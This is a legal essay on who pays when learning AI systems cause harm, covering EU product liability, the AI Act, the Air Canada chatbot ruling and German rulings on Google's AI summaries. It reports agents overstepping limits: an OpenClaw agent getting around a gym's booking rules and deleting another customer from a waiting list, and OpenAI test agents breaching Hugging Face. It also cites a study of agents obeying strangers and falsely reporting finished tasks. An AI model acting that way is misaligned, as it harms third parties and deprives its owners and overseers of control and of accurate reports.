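The first person harmed by a newly learned behaviour presents a harder case, and much depends on how the court describes the defect. The court could define it as this robot's practice of using the stairs for storage, which nobody could have found at the factory because it did not exist yet. It could instead define the defect as a learning system with nothing to stop it from blocking the stairs, which any competent engineer could have found. The second description fits recital 32 better. Learning systems were also known to be unpredictable. A European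 Commission report had noted that AI makes a product's behaviour harder to predict.

Knowing that a product may behave unpredictably can't be enough to defeat the defence, though. If it were, no drug company could ever succeed with it, because they all know that a new medicine may have unknown side effects. A better test is whether existing methods could have revealed the particular kind of danger. Simulating the robot in a thousand furnished houses for three months might well have shown toys piling up on stairs. The defence would fit better if the robot had learned to use its sensors in a way that disrupted a medical implant through an effect unknown to science.

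The defence also depends on where the accident happens, so the visitor could win in Finland but lose in Germany on the same evidence. A state can keep an existing exclusion of the defence if it notifies the Commission by 9 December 2026. It can introduce a new exclusion only for specific categories of products, and only if doing so is a proportionate way to serve the public interest. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that Finland is keeping its exclusion, that Hungary limits the defence for medicines, and that Germany allows it except for genetic engineering products.

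### Whether a careful developer should pay

Erdélyi (2023) argues that manufacturers can't be expected to answer for errors from self-learning after the sale unless someone can trace them to a mistake in manufacture, design or information. Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, develop a more detailed version of this view for US law. They propose that courts examine an AI system's goals, its ability to predict consequences and its safeguards as evidence of what its developer intended, could foresee and did to prevent harm.

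Under this approach, the developer is not at fault if no reasonable developer could have predicted the behaviour and no weakness in the safeguards made it possible. Mukherjee and Chang argue that this protects companies that innovate in good faith and keeps liability tied to foreseeable risk.

The excuse is limited because developers are responsible for knowing whatever a reasonable inquiry would have revealed and whatever the system itself predicted. If the robot's planning software had calculated a 1% chance that somebody would trip on the stairs, the company couldn't call the accident unforeseeable, even if no employee had seen the figure.

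Mukherjee and Chang's discussion of a robotaxi accident in October 2023 also shows that an unusual sequence of events does little to excuse a maker. A human-driven car hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi hit her too, misclassified the collision and tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. Mukherjee and Chang consider this strong evidence of a design defect, because other developers' cars were designed to stop after a collision.

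They would probably find fault in the stairs case too, because the robot had no safeguard for stairs. Their approach and strict liability give different results when a company tested sensibly and built good safeguards, but the robot it sold still learned something dangerous. The company then bears the loss under strict liability, while a visitor bears it under their approach, even if the visitor was careful.

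The European Union calls liability without fault the "sole means" of fairly dividing the risks of modern technological production. The company chose to sell a robot that goes on learning, and it can spread the cost. If 100,000 robots cause ten such accidents a year, the total is €800,000, or €8 per robot. Like the residual liability rule, strict liability also gives the company a reason to look for dangers that nobody has noticed yet. The visitor doesn't have to argue about what a reasonable developer could have predicted, which she would struggle to win.

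Izquierdo Grau fears that the development risk defence would leave victims of AI products with no claim, and wants lawmakers to abolish it for these products or judges to interpret it very narrowly. Even Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Fluid Agency in AI Systems*, suggest holding developers strictly liable, regardless of fault, in high-risk areas when nobody can separate the human's contribution from the AI's.

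There are reasonable objections to removing the defence. Most respondents to the EU's public consultation opposed the change, according to Izquierdo Grau. Manufacturers might stop their robots from learning after the sale, which would be a loss to someone whose robot had learned to work around a wheelchair. And if no research could have revealed a danger, making the company pay won't lead it to discover the danger sooner.

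That last objection is the strongest, but it applies to few accidents. The company could at least have sold a robot with fixed behaviour, or limited where it could put things. The visitor had no such choice, so it seems fairer for the company to pay. In the rare cases where research would not have helped, strict liability only compensates the victim, which insurance might also do.

### The abandoned AI Liability Directive

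In 2022 the Commission proposed a second directive, the AI Liability Directive, for claims that depend on fault. According to *Catastrophic Liability*, it would have given claimants access to documentation about high-risk AI systems. It would also have let courts presume a causal link in some cases. The directive would have been most useful to people like the home-care company's client, who has to prove fault against an operator.

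*Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) reports that the Commission formally withdrew the proposal on 6 October 2025 because it saw "no foreseeable agreement" between the European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments. Victims therefore have an EU right to evidence when they sue a manufacturer over a defective product, but depend on national rules when they sue an operator for carelessness.

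### Duties under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act, a regulation from 2024, sets out what companies must do to prevent harm, but it doesn't give victims a right to compensation. Its strictest duties for AI products apply to systems it classifies as high-risk. It divides these duties between the *provider*, which develops the system, and the *deployer*, which uses it professionally, so a family with a robot at home counts as neither.

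The provider must assess and reduce risks, check the quality of training data, make human oversight possible and monitor the system once it is in use. The deployer must follow the instructions, keep the system's logs and assign competent people to oversee it. If the deployer has reason to think the system is dangerous, it must suspend use and inform the provider. Reed and colleagues find the Act's terms unhelpful because they don't separately identify the intermediate firms that adapt a model for a more specific use.

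Izquierdo Grau explains that when a high-risk AI system is a safety component of certain products, including many machines, the product's manufacturer takes on the provider's duties. The household robot might qualify if its AI keeps it from hurting people.

These duties can help a victim indirectly. If the law requires a robot to keep a log and the robot can't, a court must presume it is defective, provided the requirement was meant to prevent the kind of injury the victim suffered. But *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) points out that the AI Act gives only the authorities access to companies' documentation, so a victim must still ask a court for it.

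The 2024 text of the AI Act set 2 August 2026 as the starting date for most duties on high-risk systems, and 2 August 2027 for AI in products such as machinery. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. A victim who relies on a breach of the Act must therefore first check that the duty already applied to the robot.

### Twenty-seven national laws

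EU states have until 9 December 2026 to write the Product Liability Directive into national law. In late summer, Reed Smith found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve others had drafts, with Germany, Slovakia and the Netherlands furthest along. Seven, including France and Ireland, had taken first steps, while Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress.

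Delay matters because a directive binds governments, and a private person generally can't enforce it against a company until her country has passed a law implementing it. Courts must interpret existing national law to fit the directive as far as they can, but they can't rewrite that law. If the visitor in the robot example lives in a country that misses the deadline, she may still have to argue that software is a product.

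The national laws will also differ, although the directive is supposed to prevent this on most points. Finland and Sweden have drafted less demanding conditions for presuming a defect when proof is difficult. Denmark wants to keep a rule that requires distributors to prove they did not make the product dangerous. Reed Smith expects that courts may have to decide whether such differences are lawful.

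## Agents acting for a business or a private user: Air Canada's chatbot and a booking agent in Australia

The EU's Product Liability Directive does not cover purely financial loss, so it does not help a passenger who overpays for a flight because a chatbot gave wrong advice. It also does not help a firm whose reputation is damaged or a gym member who loses her place in a queue. They have to rely on older laws on negligence, contracts and defamation. These laws work fairly well when a business runs the software, because the victim knows whom to sue and the business can usually pay, but much less well when a private person uses the software to act on their behalf.

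### A refund that did not exist

On 11 November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario, and Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. The airline reduces fares for people travelling because of a death in the immediate family. Its chatbot told Moffatt that passengers who had already travelled could claim the reduction within 90 days of buying the ticket. But the airline does not accept claims after travel, and the chatbot's answer linked to a page with the correct rule.

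Moffatt bought tickets in both directions, applied within a week and spent months trying to get the money. Christopher Rivers decided the claim in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) for the Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims in British Columbia. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but did not explain why. Rivers replied that the airline was in effect claiming the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called this "a remarkable submission". *AI and Liability* (2026), by the security expert Bruce Schneier, attributes the phrase about a separate entity to the airline, but it was Rivers's summary of the airline's argument.

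The claim was for *negligent misrepresentation*. Moffatt had to show that the airline owed a duty of care, that its statement was wrong or misleading, that it had made the statement carelessly, and that relying on it was reasonable and caused a loss. Rivers found a duty because Moffatt was the airline's customer. He saw no reason why customers should check one part of a website against another, and it made no difference to him whether the information came from a chatbot or an ordinary page. He awarded C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees. (The two fares listed in the decision add up to C$10 more than the total he used, so the award seems to be C$10 too low.)

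The case is a limited guide to learned behaviour. Air Canada did not tell the tribunal how the chatbot worked, and the conversation took place less than three weeks before ChatGPT was released, so the false answer may have come from a script that somebody wrote. Rivers also found the airline careless without any evidence of what it had done to check the chatbot, so an airline that produced good test records might do better. Air Canada also relied on its contract terms but never gave the tribunal a copy. A small-claims decision does not bind other courts.

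Moffatt did not have to find out who had built the chatbot or why it went wrong. If an outside supplier was at fault, it was up to the airline to pursue the supplier.

### Google's summaries in Munich and Berlin

The victims in a German case were two publishers that had not asked the AI anything. When people searched for a Munich publisher together with the German word for a scam, which Google's search box suggested, Google's AI summary answered "Yes" and described subscription traps and other dishonest practices. It had confused the two publishers with unrelated companies. On 28 May 2026 a regional court, LG München I (2026), ordered Google to stop making most of these claims, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach.

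Google argued that it was only displaying other people's information. Under German case law, that would make it liable only after someone pointed out an obvious violation. The court disagreed because none of the linked pages connected the publishers with the dubious companies. The claim was therefore Google's own, and only Google could influence the AI and its algorithms. Google also argued that users know they should check AI answers. The court replied that the chance to disprove a statement does not normally excuse whoever made it, and that a summary nobody could trust would be little use.

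There was also a practical reason to hold Google answerable for the false claim. The websites had never made it, so the publishers could not sue them and might otherwise have had nobody to sue.

German law does not require fault for an order to stop, so the court did not have to decide whether anyone at Google had been careless. The publishers got no damages, which generally do require fault under German law. Because the publishers had complained, the court also left open whether Google must check a summary before anyone complains. If it need not, the first victim of an unexpected falsehood could get it removed but might not get compensation.

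Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, sees German courts converging on this kind of liability and cites related rulings from Frankfurt, Hamburg and Hamm. That seems premature. Four days after the Munich decision, a Berlin court rejected trademark and unfair competition claims over AI search results (Grünecker, *AI Search Engines Before German Courts*, 2026). The Berlin court thought users understand such summaries as drawn from other websites. *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (So, 2026) reports that Google planned to appeal the Munich ruling.

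Even if each error is small, the stakes are large because there are so many errors. The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026) cites an analysis in which 91% of the summaries were correct. Schneier estimates 16,000 wrong summaries a second from a similar error rate. This estimate is too high because it assumes that every search produces a summary, but even a small fraction of that number would be too many to check by hand.

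### A place on the waiting list

In August 2026 ABC News reported on an Australian man, whom it called Andrew, and his AI assistant, a story retold in ACS's *AI agent hacks gym to book workout*. Andrew used OpenClaw, open-source software that connects a language model to a person's accounts and online services. He asked it to book his gym classes, and it reportedly got around the gym's restrictions and reserved classes months ahead. Later, when he was fourth on a waiting list, he asked whether it could move him up. It removed the customer in first place, which moved him to third, and it could not put her back.

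Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* says the other customer lost a place in the class itself, but ACS and the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), the government's cyber security agency, both refer to the waiting list. The official notice by ASD (2026) may also make the story look more reliable than it is, because it relies on ABC's report. Andrew works for a company that sells AI products, and many readers doubted him.

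If the story is true, at least four parties contributed. Andrew set the goal, OpenClaw gave the model the means to act, the model chose the method, and the booking system reportedly lacked basic checks on who could change a booking. The table roughly outlines the possible claims under general common-law principles. An Australian court would also have to apply local statutes.

| Claim against | By the displaced customer | By the gym |
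|---|---|---|
| Andrew, the user | Weak: a tiny loss, and no contract between them | Fairly strong if his membership terms forbid getting around the booking rules |
| OpenClaw's makers | Very weak | Weak: they did not run the agent, and the gym's own system was open to it |
| Model developer | Very weak | Possible in negligence, but hard to prove |
| The gym | Fairly strong if its terms promise her a place in order | Not applicable, though it may have a claim against its software supplier |

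The displaced customer's main difficulty is that her loss is purely financial, and common-law courts seldom make a careless stranger pay for that kind of loss. Moffatt overcame this because he was the airline's customer, but Andrew had no such relationship with the person ahead of him. She would more naturally complain to the gym, which can restore her place.

If the list had been for a hospital scan and the delay had made her illness worse, she would have a physical injury and a real reason to sue. A court would then have to ask what each party should have foreseen.

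Much would depend on what Andrew knew. He didn't tell the agent to remove anyone, and few people would expect it to. But if he knew the agent had already got around the gym's restrictions once, he had a warning before he asked about the waiting list. ASD advises people to use agents only for low-risk tasks and to approve an agent's actions, especially when they might affect other people or outside services. Booking a gym class looks like a low-risk task. The advice to approve actions is more useful here, because Andrew could have refused the removal without having predicted it.

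A claim against the model developer would again raise the question of whether the harm was foreseeable. ASD had already warned that agents may take shortcuts that achieve a goal in a way the user does not want, so the general danger was known. Ryan Calo, a law professor quoted by Axios, doubts that US courts would impose strict liability on AI makers if the courts consider AI socially useful, so victims would have to prove careless testing, release, monitoring or safeguards. Calo also commented on AI models that attacked another platform during tests. He said that showing such an incident was foreseeable "shouldn't be so hard now that it's begun to happen", according to the Tech Policy Lab at the University of Washington.

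The gym would also need to know which model Andrew used. It was reportedly one of Anthropic's Claude models, but Peter Steinberger, who created OpenClaw, told ACS that the exact model was not specified. He also said that the latest models from leading companies usually refuse such behaviour. This could help a claimant, since it suggests a safer design was available, but it could also help a developer whose customer had chosen an old model.

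The gym's share of the liability could be large. An engineer at the security company Illumio told ACS that Andrew's goal was the trigger, the AI's autonomy was the accelerant, and the broken checks were the vulnerability. Even if all three were necessary, a court dividing damages would have to choose the percentages.

### What contracts can move

The businesses in such a chain usually try to agree on the percentages beforehand. In a *disclaimer*, a supplier declines to promise that the product will work properly. Open-source licences, for example, commonly provide software "as is". A *cap* limits what one party can recover from the other, often to the fees paid over some period. An *indemnity* is a promise to cover somebody else's losses, including what they have to pay outsiders.

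Suppose an airline rents a chatbot for $60,000 a year under a contract that caps the supplier's liability at one year's fees. The chatbot wrongly promises refunds to 1,000 passengers, who each lose $650. The airline owes them $650,000. Even if the supplier caused the whole problem, the airline can recover only $60,000 and must bear the other $590,000. The airline at least had lawyers and could have negotiated a higher cap or bought insurance.

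A private user normally has to accept the developer's terms as they are. Suppose someone like Andrew pays $20 a month for a model. The terms cap the developer's liability to him at a year's fees and require him to indemnify the developer against claims arising from his use. His agent causes the gym a loss of $5,000, for which both he and the developer are liable. If the gym sues him, he can recover at most $240 from the developer and bears the other $4,760. If the gym sues the developer instead, the developer can claim the $5,000 back from him. Unless consumer law makes the terms unenforceable, the user bears nearly all the loss in both cases, even though he understood the software least.

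Andrew's contract with the developer doesn't bind the gym or the displaced customer, because they didn't agree to it. The gym can still collect $5,000 from the developer if the developer is liable to it under general law. The developer can then seek repayment from Andrew under his indemnity, but it carries the risk that he can't pay. An indemnity from a private person is worth little against a large claim, so the developer still has some reason to prevent serious accidents, though less reason to prevent small ones.

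However, a victim's contract can limit their rights. Air Canada might have relied on its contract with Moffatt if it had produced the relevant terms, and a gym can limit what it promises about its waiting lists.

### The analogy with a human agent

Agency law already has rules for people who act on behalf of others. A *principal* authorises an *agent* to act for her. She is bound by the contracts the agent makes within that authority, and also by contracts outside it if she led the other party to believe the agent had permission. A related rule makes employers liable for their staff's wrongs.

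Schneier argues that the law should treat AI agents as agents of whoever deploys them. If a company would be liable for a human writer's mistakes, it should still be liable when it replaces the writer with a machine. Hyperdimensional's *A Legal Framework for AI Agents* also favours agency law, updated step by step, because nobody can foresee enough of the complications to design a whole new framework.

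Schneier's argument is persuasive in Air Canada's case. The airline put the chatbot on its website to answer customers' questions, and the chatbot was doing that when it gave the wrong answer. A rule that excused the airline would reward it for using a less reliable source of advice than its staff.

The analogy is much less helpful for the waiting list. If Andrew had asked a human assistant to get him into the class, and the assistant had secretly broken into the gym's computer, Andrew could argue that he never authorised this. He might win, but the gym could still sue the assistant. Nobody can sue a software agent, so if it acts outside the user's authority, the gym may be able to sue only the companies behind the software. Agency law therefore helps least when the agent does something its user never imagined.

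Courts could close this gap by treating everything a software agent does as authorised. That would be simple, and probably fair to a business that chose to replace its staff. For a private user, it would be stricter than the usual rule for human agents, and he could not recover his loss from the agent, as a principal ordinarily can when a human agent disobeys.

Unlike a human assistant, an AI agent also has a developer, which trained the model, set limits on its behaviour and may be able to change it for every customer at once. Anat Lior, a law professor interviewed by Axios, thinks leading AI developers are often best placed to bear primary responsibility, with a share for companies that host or deploy the model if their choices contributed to the harm. Agency law has no obvious place for the developer, so it would have to work alongside negligence and product liability.

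### Whom the agents obeyed

Agency law also assumes that an agent knows who its principal is. Shapira, Wendler and colleagues tested this, among other things, in *Agents of Chaos* (2026). They gave six OpenClaw agents their own virtual machines, email accounts and memory, and connected them to a chat service. Four ran on the open-weight model Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had an *owner*, who set it up and could change its permissions, and everyone else was a *non-owner*. For two weeks, twenty AI researchers interacted with the agents, and some tried to make them misbehave.

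The agents did not reliably distinguish owners from non-owners. In some cases they followed instructions from non-owners and gave them access they should not have had. They were also vulnerable to people posing as their owners. Shapira and colleagues stress that a display name in a chat does not prove authority, which a careful human assistant would normally recognize. Sometimes an agent reported that it had finished a task when it had not, which would have misled an owner who relied on the report.

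The study shows that these failures can happen, but not how often. The researchers were looking for weaknesses and needed only one successful attempt to demonstrate each. Some attempts failed, including one to manipulate an agent socially and another to get help forging an email. The software was unreliable, and the agents seldom took the initiative. Newer models may well do better.

The owner's instructions are only part of the evidence a court needs. Suppose Andrew's agent had removed the customer because a stranger told it to. Andrew would be much less responsible, though he might still be to blame for letting strangers give the agent instructions. The developer might be to blame for a model that obeyed anyone who wrote to it. Without a log that identifies who gave each instruction, nobody could tell this case from one in which Andrew gave the order himself.

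### Singapore divides the work in advance

Singapore's government has issued guidelines that try to settle who does what before an agent causes harm. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) announced them in January. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) revised them in May after feedback from more than 60 companies, and the current version is IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). It is mainly for organisations that deploy agents, whether built in-house or bought.

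| Party | What the framework asks for |
|---|---|
| Deploying organisation | Decide whether the task suits an agent; limit its tools and access; test it; introduce it gradually and monitor it; require human approval for high-stakes or irreversible actions |
| Outside suppliers, such as model developers | Agree with the deploying organisation on who has which duties and bears which risks |
| User | Use the agent responsibly, after the organisation has explained what it can do, what data it can reach and what the user must do |

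CMS's *Singapore Issues Global First Agentic AI Model Governance Framework at Davos* adds that users should have enough information to hold the organisation accountable. IMDA also wants organisations to check that human approval works, for example by measuring how often people overrule the agent and how quickly they respond. Response time matters because someone who approves every request within a second is probably not reading them.

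The approval rule suits situations nobody specified, because an organisation can apply it to a whole class of actions. It could require approval before an agent changes anything that belongs to another person, without having to foresee that the agent might remove a gym member from a waiting list. Software outside the model should enforce the rule. Shapira and colleagues found that their agents could not reliably recognise when to defer to their owners, so an agent left to decide what needs approval might never request it.

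The framework would easily fit Air Canada, an organisation with customers and perhaps a supplier, but it fits Andrew badly. He chose the software, gave it access, set the task and benefited from the result, so he had the duties of both the organisation and the user, without a safety team or a contract he could negotiate. The framework is also guidance, so it gives the displaced customer no right to compensation, though a court might use it as evidence of what a careful business would have done.

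### Pomeranians, pit bulls, foxes and wolves

Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center propose a classification based on medieval English animal law. The classification sorts AI systems by the risk they pose and by whether a person or organisation can be held accountable for them (Farrar, 2026, *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?*).

| | Someone is accountable | Nobody clearly is |
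|---|---|---|
| Low risk | Pomeranian: a city's chatbot that gives businesses wrong advice | Fox: an open model that thousands of developers copy and modify |
| High risk | Pit bull: a system that ranks emergency patients or drives a car | Wolf: a network of agents that earn money and create more agents without human oversight |

The owner of a Pomeranian pays for the harm it does. Pit bulls need closer regulation, but they too have owners who can pay. Society mostly tolerates foxes, though someone who releases a malicious model or acts with extreme carelessness could still be liable. Wolves are the main worry because a person bitten by one has nobody to sue, as Weinstock explains in an interview with Harvard (2026).

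The classification helps regulators decide where to act before an accident, for example by requiring every high-risk agent to have a registered owner. It is less useful for dividing a loss. A dog usually has one owner, but Andrew's agent had a user, the makers of OpenClaw and a model developer, and the classification does not set their shares of the loss.

It can also be hard to tell how dangerous an agent is. Andrew's seemed harmless while it was booking gym classes, but the same model with access to a hospital's appointments could do serious harm. Risk depends on the agent's access as much as on the task, so an agent can move into a more dangerous category when its user connects it to another account. Traditional common law offers a partial answer in its rule for tame animals, which made a keeper strictly liable if he knew his animal had dangerous tendencies. A similar rule for agents would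 treat Andrew more strictly once he knew his agent had got around the gym's restrictions.

Having an owner does not guarantee control, either. Farrar compares the wolf scenario to a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a security test, even though OpenAI had both built the agents and was running them.

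## OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face: a developer with no user to share the blame

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running in an internal security test gained unauthorized access to the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In the Australian gym case, the user, the makers of the agent software and the model developer could each blame the others. Here OpenAI filled all three roles of developer, operator and user, because it had trained the models, set up the test and given the agents their task. It had little to blame except the agents themselves, and a California law in effect since January 2026 forbids defendants from blaming the agents.

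### What OpenAI reported

OpenAI said that two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more advanced unreleased model, were running with reduced safety restrictions when the breach occurred, according to TechSpot's *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack*. On 26 August OpenAI published a technical report on the incident, and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published an independent one.

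Some security researchers blame human error and suspect OpenAI's staff had not properly isolated the test. If they are right, this was an ordinary computer security failure. If the agents escaped a carefully isolated test, it is closer to Matthias's case of a machine whose behavior nobody could predict.

### LASST v. OpenAI

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI Group PBC and the OpenAI Foundation in San Francisco Superior Court over the breach on 29 September 2026. The New York nonprofit works mainly on catastrophic risks from advanced AI and biotechnology. Its lawsuit appears to be the first public case seeking to hold an AI developer liable for harm by its rogue systems, according to a CNBC report cited in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026).

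LASST alleges that OpenAI ran the test without the classifiers, or filters, that normally stop its models from attempting high-risk hacking, and that about 700 agents took part in the breach. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), LASST also alleges that OpenAI took a compromised part of its test system offline on 5 July and resumed testing on 7 July, three days before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. Much of this comes from the two August reports, which makes it harder for OpenAI to deny.

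LASST goes further and argues that OpenAI knew its agents were out of control and lacked proper safeguards, according to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*. The dates suggest that OpenAI knew of a problem inside its own test system, but they don't prove LASST's claim on their own, or suggest that OpenAI knew the agents could reach another company.

The main claim is that OpenAI broke California's Comprehensive Computer Data Access and Fraud Act, section 502 of the state's Penal Code. The Act prohibits knowingly accessing a computer without permission, or causing such access. Only the computer's owner or lessee can sue under the Act, and LASST is neither. It therefore relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law, which lets a plaintiff challenge a business practice for breaking another law or for being unfair.

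LASST argues that the practice is unfair because OpenAI makes others bear the harm from its unsafe decisions. Lotz (2026) reports in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* that the complaint refers to an open letter in which OpenAI and other technology leaders urged organisations to prioritise cyber defence.

To have *standing*, the right to bring the case, LASST must show that it was injured itself. It says its staff diverted dozens of hours from other projects to brief regulators, civil society and the public about the incident. In 2023 the California Supreme Court accepted diverted staff time as an injury in the California Medical Association's case against the insurer Aetna. Time spent preparing the lawsuit doesn't count, however. OpenAI can reply that briefing people about dangerous AI is LASST's normal work.

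LASST wants an injunction forbidding OpenAI to knowingly access computers without authorisation, directly or through its agents. It also wants an order against unlawful or unfair business practices, and payment of its lawyers' fees. To show that the danger continues, it lists other incidents involving OpenAI's agents, including an attack in May on RubyGems, a service that distributes software, and others on Australian government websites.

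LASST does not ask for damages, which a private plaintiff can't get under the Unfair Competition Law anyway. Hugging Face would therefore receive nothing even if LASST won on every point.

OpenAI calls the breach "a serious incident" and says it has taken several actions in response, but it calls the lawsuit "completely without merit". The latest reported step in the case is the filing.

### The victim that did not sue

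Hugging Face would have been the obvious plaintiff. In July its chief executive, Clément Delangue, instead asked OpenAI for complete records of what the agents did, so that researchers would not have to rely on OpenAI's summary, and for $100 million worth of computing power for people building new cyber defences. Tyler Whitmer, LASST's founder, told Wired that Hugging Face did not act for "structural reasons". A company that hosts other developers' models may well find it awkward to sue one of the largest developers.

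Delangue first asks for answerability rather than liability. Hugging Face had reviewed more than 17,000 of the agents' actions, so it already knew a good deal about what they had done in its systems. OpenAI had the evidence of how the agents came to do it. Delangue could not force OpenAI to hand this over, whereas a plaintiff can ask a court to order disclosure.

State officials have more power. Axios reports that more than a dozen state attorneys general (fifteen, according to Constantin) asked OpenAI in a letter to preserve documents about the incident. The letter doesn't accuse OpenAI of breaking a particular law, but it could precede investigations under consumer-protection, privacy or computer-crime statutes. An attorney general who sued would not have to show diverted staff time.

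### What AB 316 takes away

LASST expects OpenAI to argue that the agents, not the company, did the hacking. To counter this, LASST relies on section 1714.46 of California's Civil Code, added by *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025). When a plaintiff alleges that AI caused them harm, the section bars a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" the AI from arguing that it "autonomously caused the harm".

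The section covers every party that handles the system, including a private user such as Andrew in the gym case. Its definition of AI includes any machine-based system that infers from its input how to produce outputs that can affect physical or virtual environments. Both OpenAI's agents and a delivery robot's route planner would qualify.

| The defendant's argument | Does section 1714.46 allow it? |
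|---|---|
| The AI acted by itself, so we are not responsible | No |
| Nobody could reasonably have foreseen this kind of harm | Yes |
| The AI's behaviour did not cause the plaintiff's loss | Yes |
| We took reasonable care | Yes; where the claim is negligence, the plaintiff must still prove carelessness |
| Another company, or the victim, was partly at fault | Yes |

Two business groups, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, feared that an earlier draft of AB 316 would stop defendants from presenting any evidence about an AI system. The California Senate Judiciary Committee replied in *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) that plaintiffs would still have to prove every part of their case. Lawmakers then added the express protection for other defences in September 2025, according to the California Senate Rules Committee's *AB 316* (2025).

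The new wording is slightly odd because it lists evidence about causation and foreseeability under "affirmative defense", a term for arguments the defendant must prove. Usually the plaintiff has to prove causation. A court will probably leave that burden on the plaintiff, given what the committee said.

The committee knew of no defendant who had won with the argument before it was banned, and the only one it cited as having tried was Air Canada. Mondaq's *California eliminates the autonomous AI defense* calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted", which seems right.

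It still lets a developer make much of Matthias's argument in different words. The developer can't say "the machine decided this by itself", but it can say "no careful developer could have foreseen what the machine learned". Both claims may rest on the same facts. The first needs only proof that no person chose the act, which is true of almost all learned behaviour, while a court can test the second against warnings, earlier incidents and what other developers knew.

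The section also affects how a jury divides fault. It still allows evidence about the fault of "any other person or entity", but the AI is not a legal person. If jurors want to put 15% of the fault on the machine, as one of Nguyen and colleagues' participants did, they will have to assign that share to people or companies instead. In a damages case brought by Hugging Face, OpenAI could try to show that Hugging Face's own security was poor, but it would have no customer to blame.

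A weakness in LASST's use of section 1714.46 is that the harm must be to the plaintiff. Hugging Face's harm is obvious, but LASST's is the time its staff spent on briefings. OpenAI could argue that LASST chose to spend that time. If a court agreed, LASST might lose both the help of the section and its standing.

### Whether an unintended act can be "knowing"

Even if section 1714.46 applies, it only removes a defense. LASST must still show that OpenAI acted knowingly, and The Next Web's *AI agents are breaking into companies on their own* points out that computer-misuse laws assume a human intruder who acts with intent. Lotz reports allegations that the agents knowingly entered Hugging Face's systems without permission, and that OpenAI's employees or officers caused this "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness".

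California's Penal Code defines "knowingly" as knowing the relevant facts, whether or not the person knows the act is illegal. If an OpenAI employee had watched the agents enter another company's system and let them continue, OpenAI could therefore have caused the access knowingly, even if nobody had wanted or planned it.

The dispute will probably be mostly about what OpenAI knew beforehand. In *Global-Tech v. SEB*, a 2011 patent case, the US Supreme Court described wilful blindness as believing that a fact is highly probable and deliberately avoiding confirming it. A California court need not apply that test to a state law, but the test is a sensible guide. Restarting a test two days after a serious problem could be careless or even reckless, but it would be wilful blindness only if somebody also suspected that the agents would get into other people's computers and chose not to check.

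The number of agents complicates this. Suppose a company estimates that each agent has a 1 in 200 chance of getting out of a test. It would expect any particular agent to stay inside. But if it runs 1,200 agents, and their outcomes are independent, the probability that at least one gets out is 1 − 0.995¹²⁰⁰, or about 99.8%. The company would be almost certain of a breakout without knowing which agent would get out or whose computer it would enter.

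It seems reasonable to call that knowledge, since someone who fires into a crowd also doesn't know who will be hit. But the company has this knowledge only if it has made the estimate, so a rule that depends on knowledge gives companies a reason not to make one. The doctrine of wilful blindness only partly corrects this.

LASST, citing METR's report, also quotes the agents' own reasoning, in which some described their conduct as "out of scope and unethical". If a human tester had written this and carried on, a court might well treat the tester's knowledge as the company's. It is much less clear that a court could do the same with a model's text, which may not accurately reflect why the model acted. Treating the agents as tools when OpenAI wants an excuse is also in some tension with treating them as minds when LASST needs proof of knowledge.

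The agents' reasoning is better evidence of negligence. If a monitoring system could have read it and stopped the agents, OpenAI could have known what was happening, whether or not anyone did.

The same problem would return if LASST won. Part of the order it wants would forbid only "knowingly" accessing computers, so OpenAI could respond to a later breach by saying that nobody knew. The wider ban on unfair practices would avoid this, but it would give OpenAI's engineers little idea of what to change.

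### Negligence and strict liability in US courts

A negligence claim doesn't require knowledge. If Hugging Face had sued for the cost of repairing its systems, it could have argued that OpenAI should have foreseen the danger and prevented it.

Foreseeability looks easier to prove here than in most cases about learned behaviour. The agents' task was hacking, and OpenAI meant to keep them inside an isolated system. A developer that isolates its agents has foreseen that they might get out, even if it didn't foresee how. Ryan Calo has remarked that foreseeability should not be hard to show once such incidents have happened, and each new breach strengthens his point.

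OpenAI has a stronger argument against liability when someone outside the company uses its product. In a Florida case about a mass shooting, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. That defence depends on a user with his own plans, whereas in the Hugging Face test OpenAI's staff chose the task, the models and the safeguards.

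Carelessness is harder to prove than foreseeability. As Axios notes, the norms of reasonable AI safety practice are still developing, so there is no agreed list of precautions to compare with OpenAI's. Calo nevertheless expects negligence law to push companies towards better testing and controls, as it has in computer security.

Anat Lior suggests a way around the missing evidence. If a self-driving car runs a red light, she says, a court can infer fault from that fact alone, without examining the underlying data. A similar inference seems fair when agents leave a test meant to contain them. The inference would be weaker for a chatbot that gives one bad answer among millions, because even a careful developer can't prevent every mistake.

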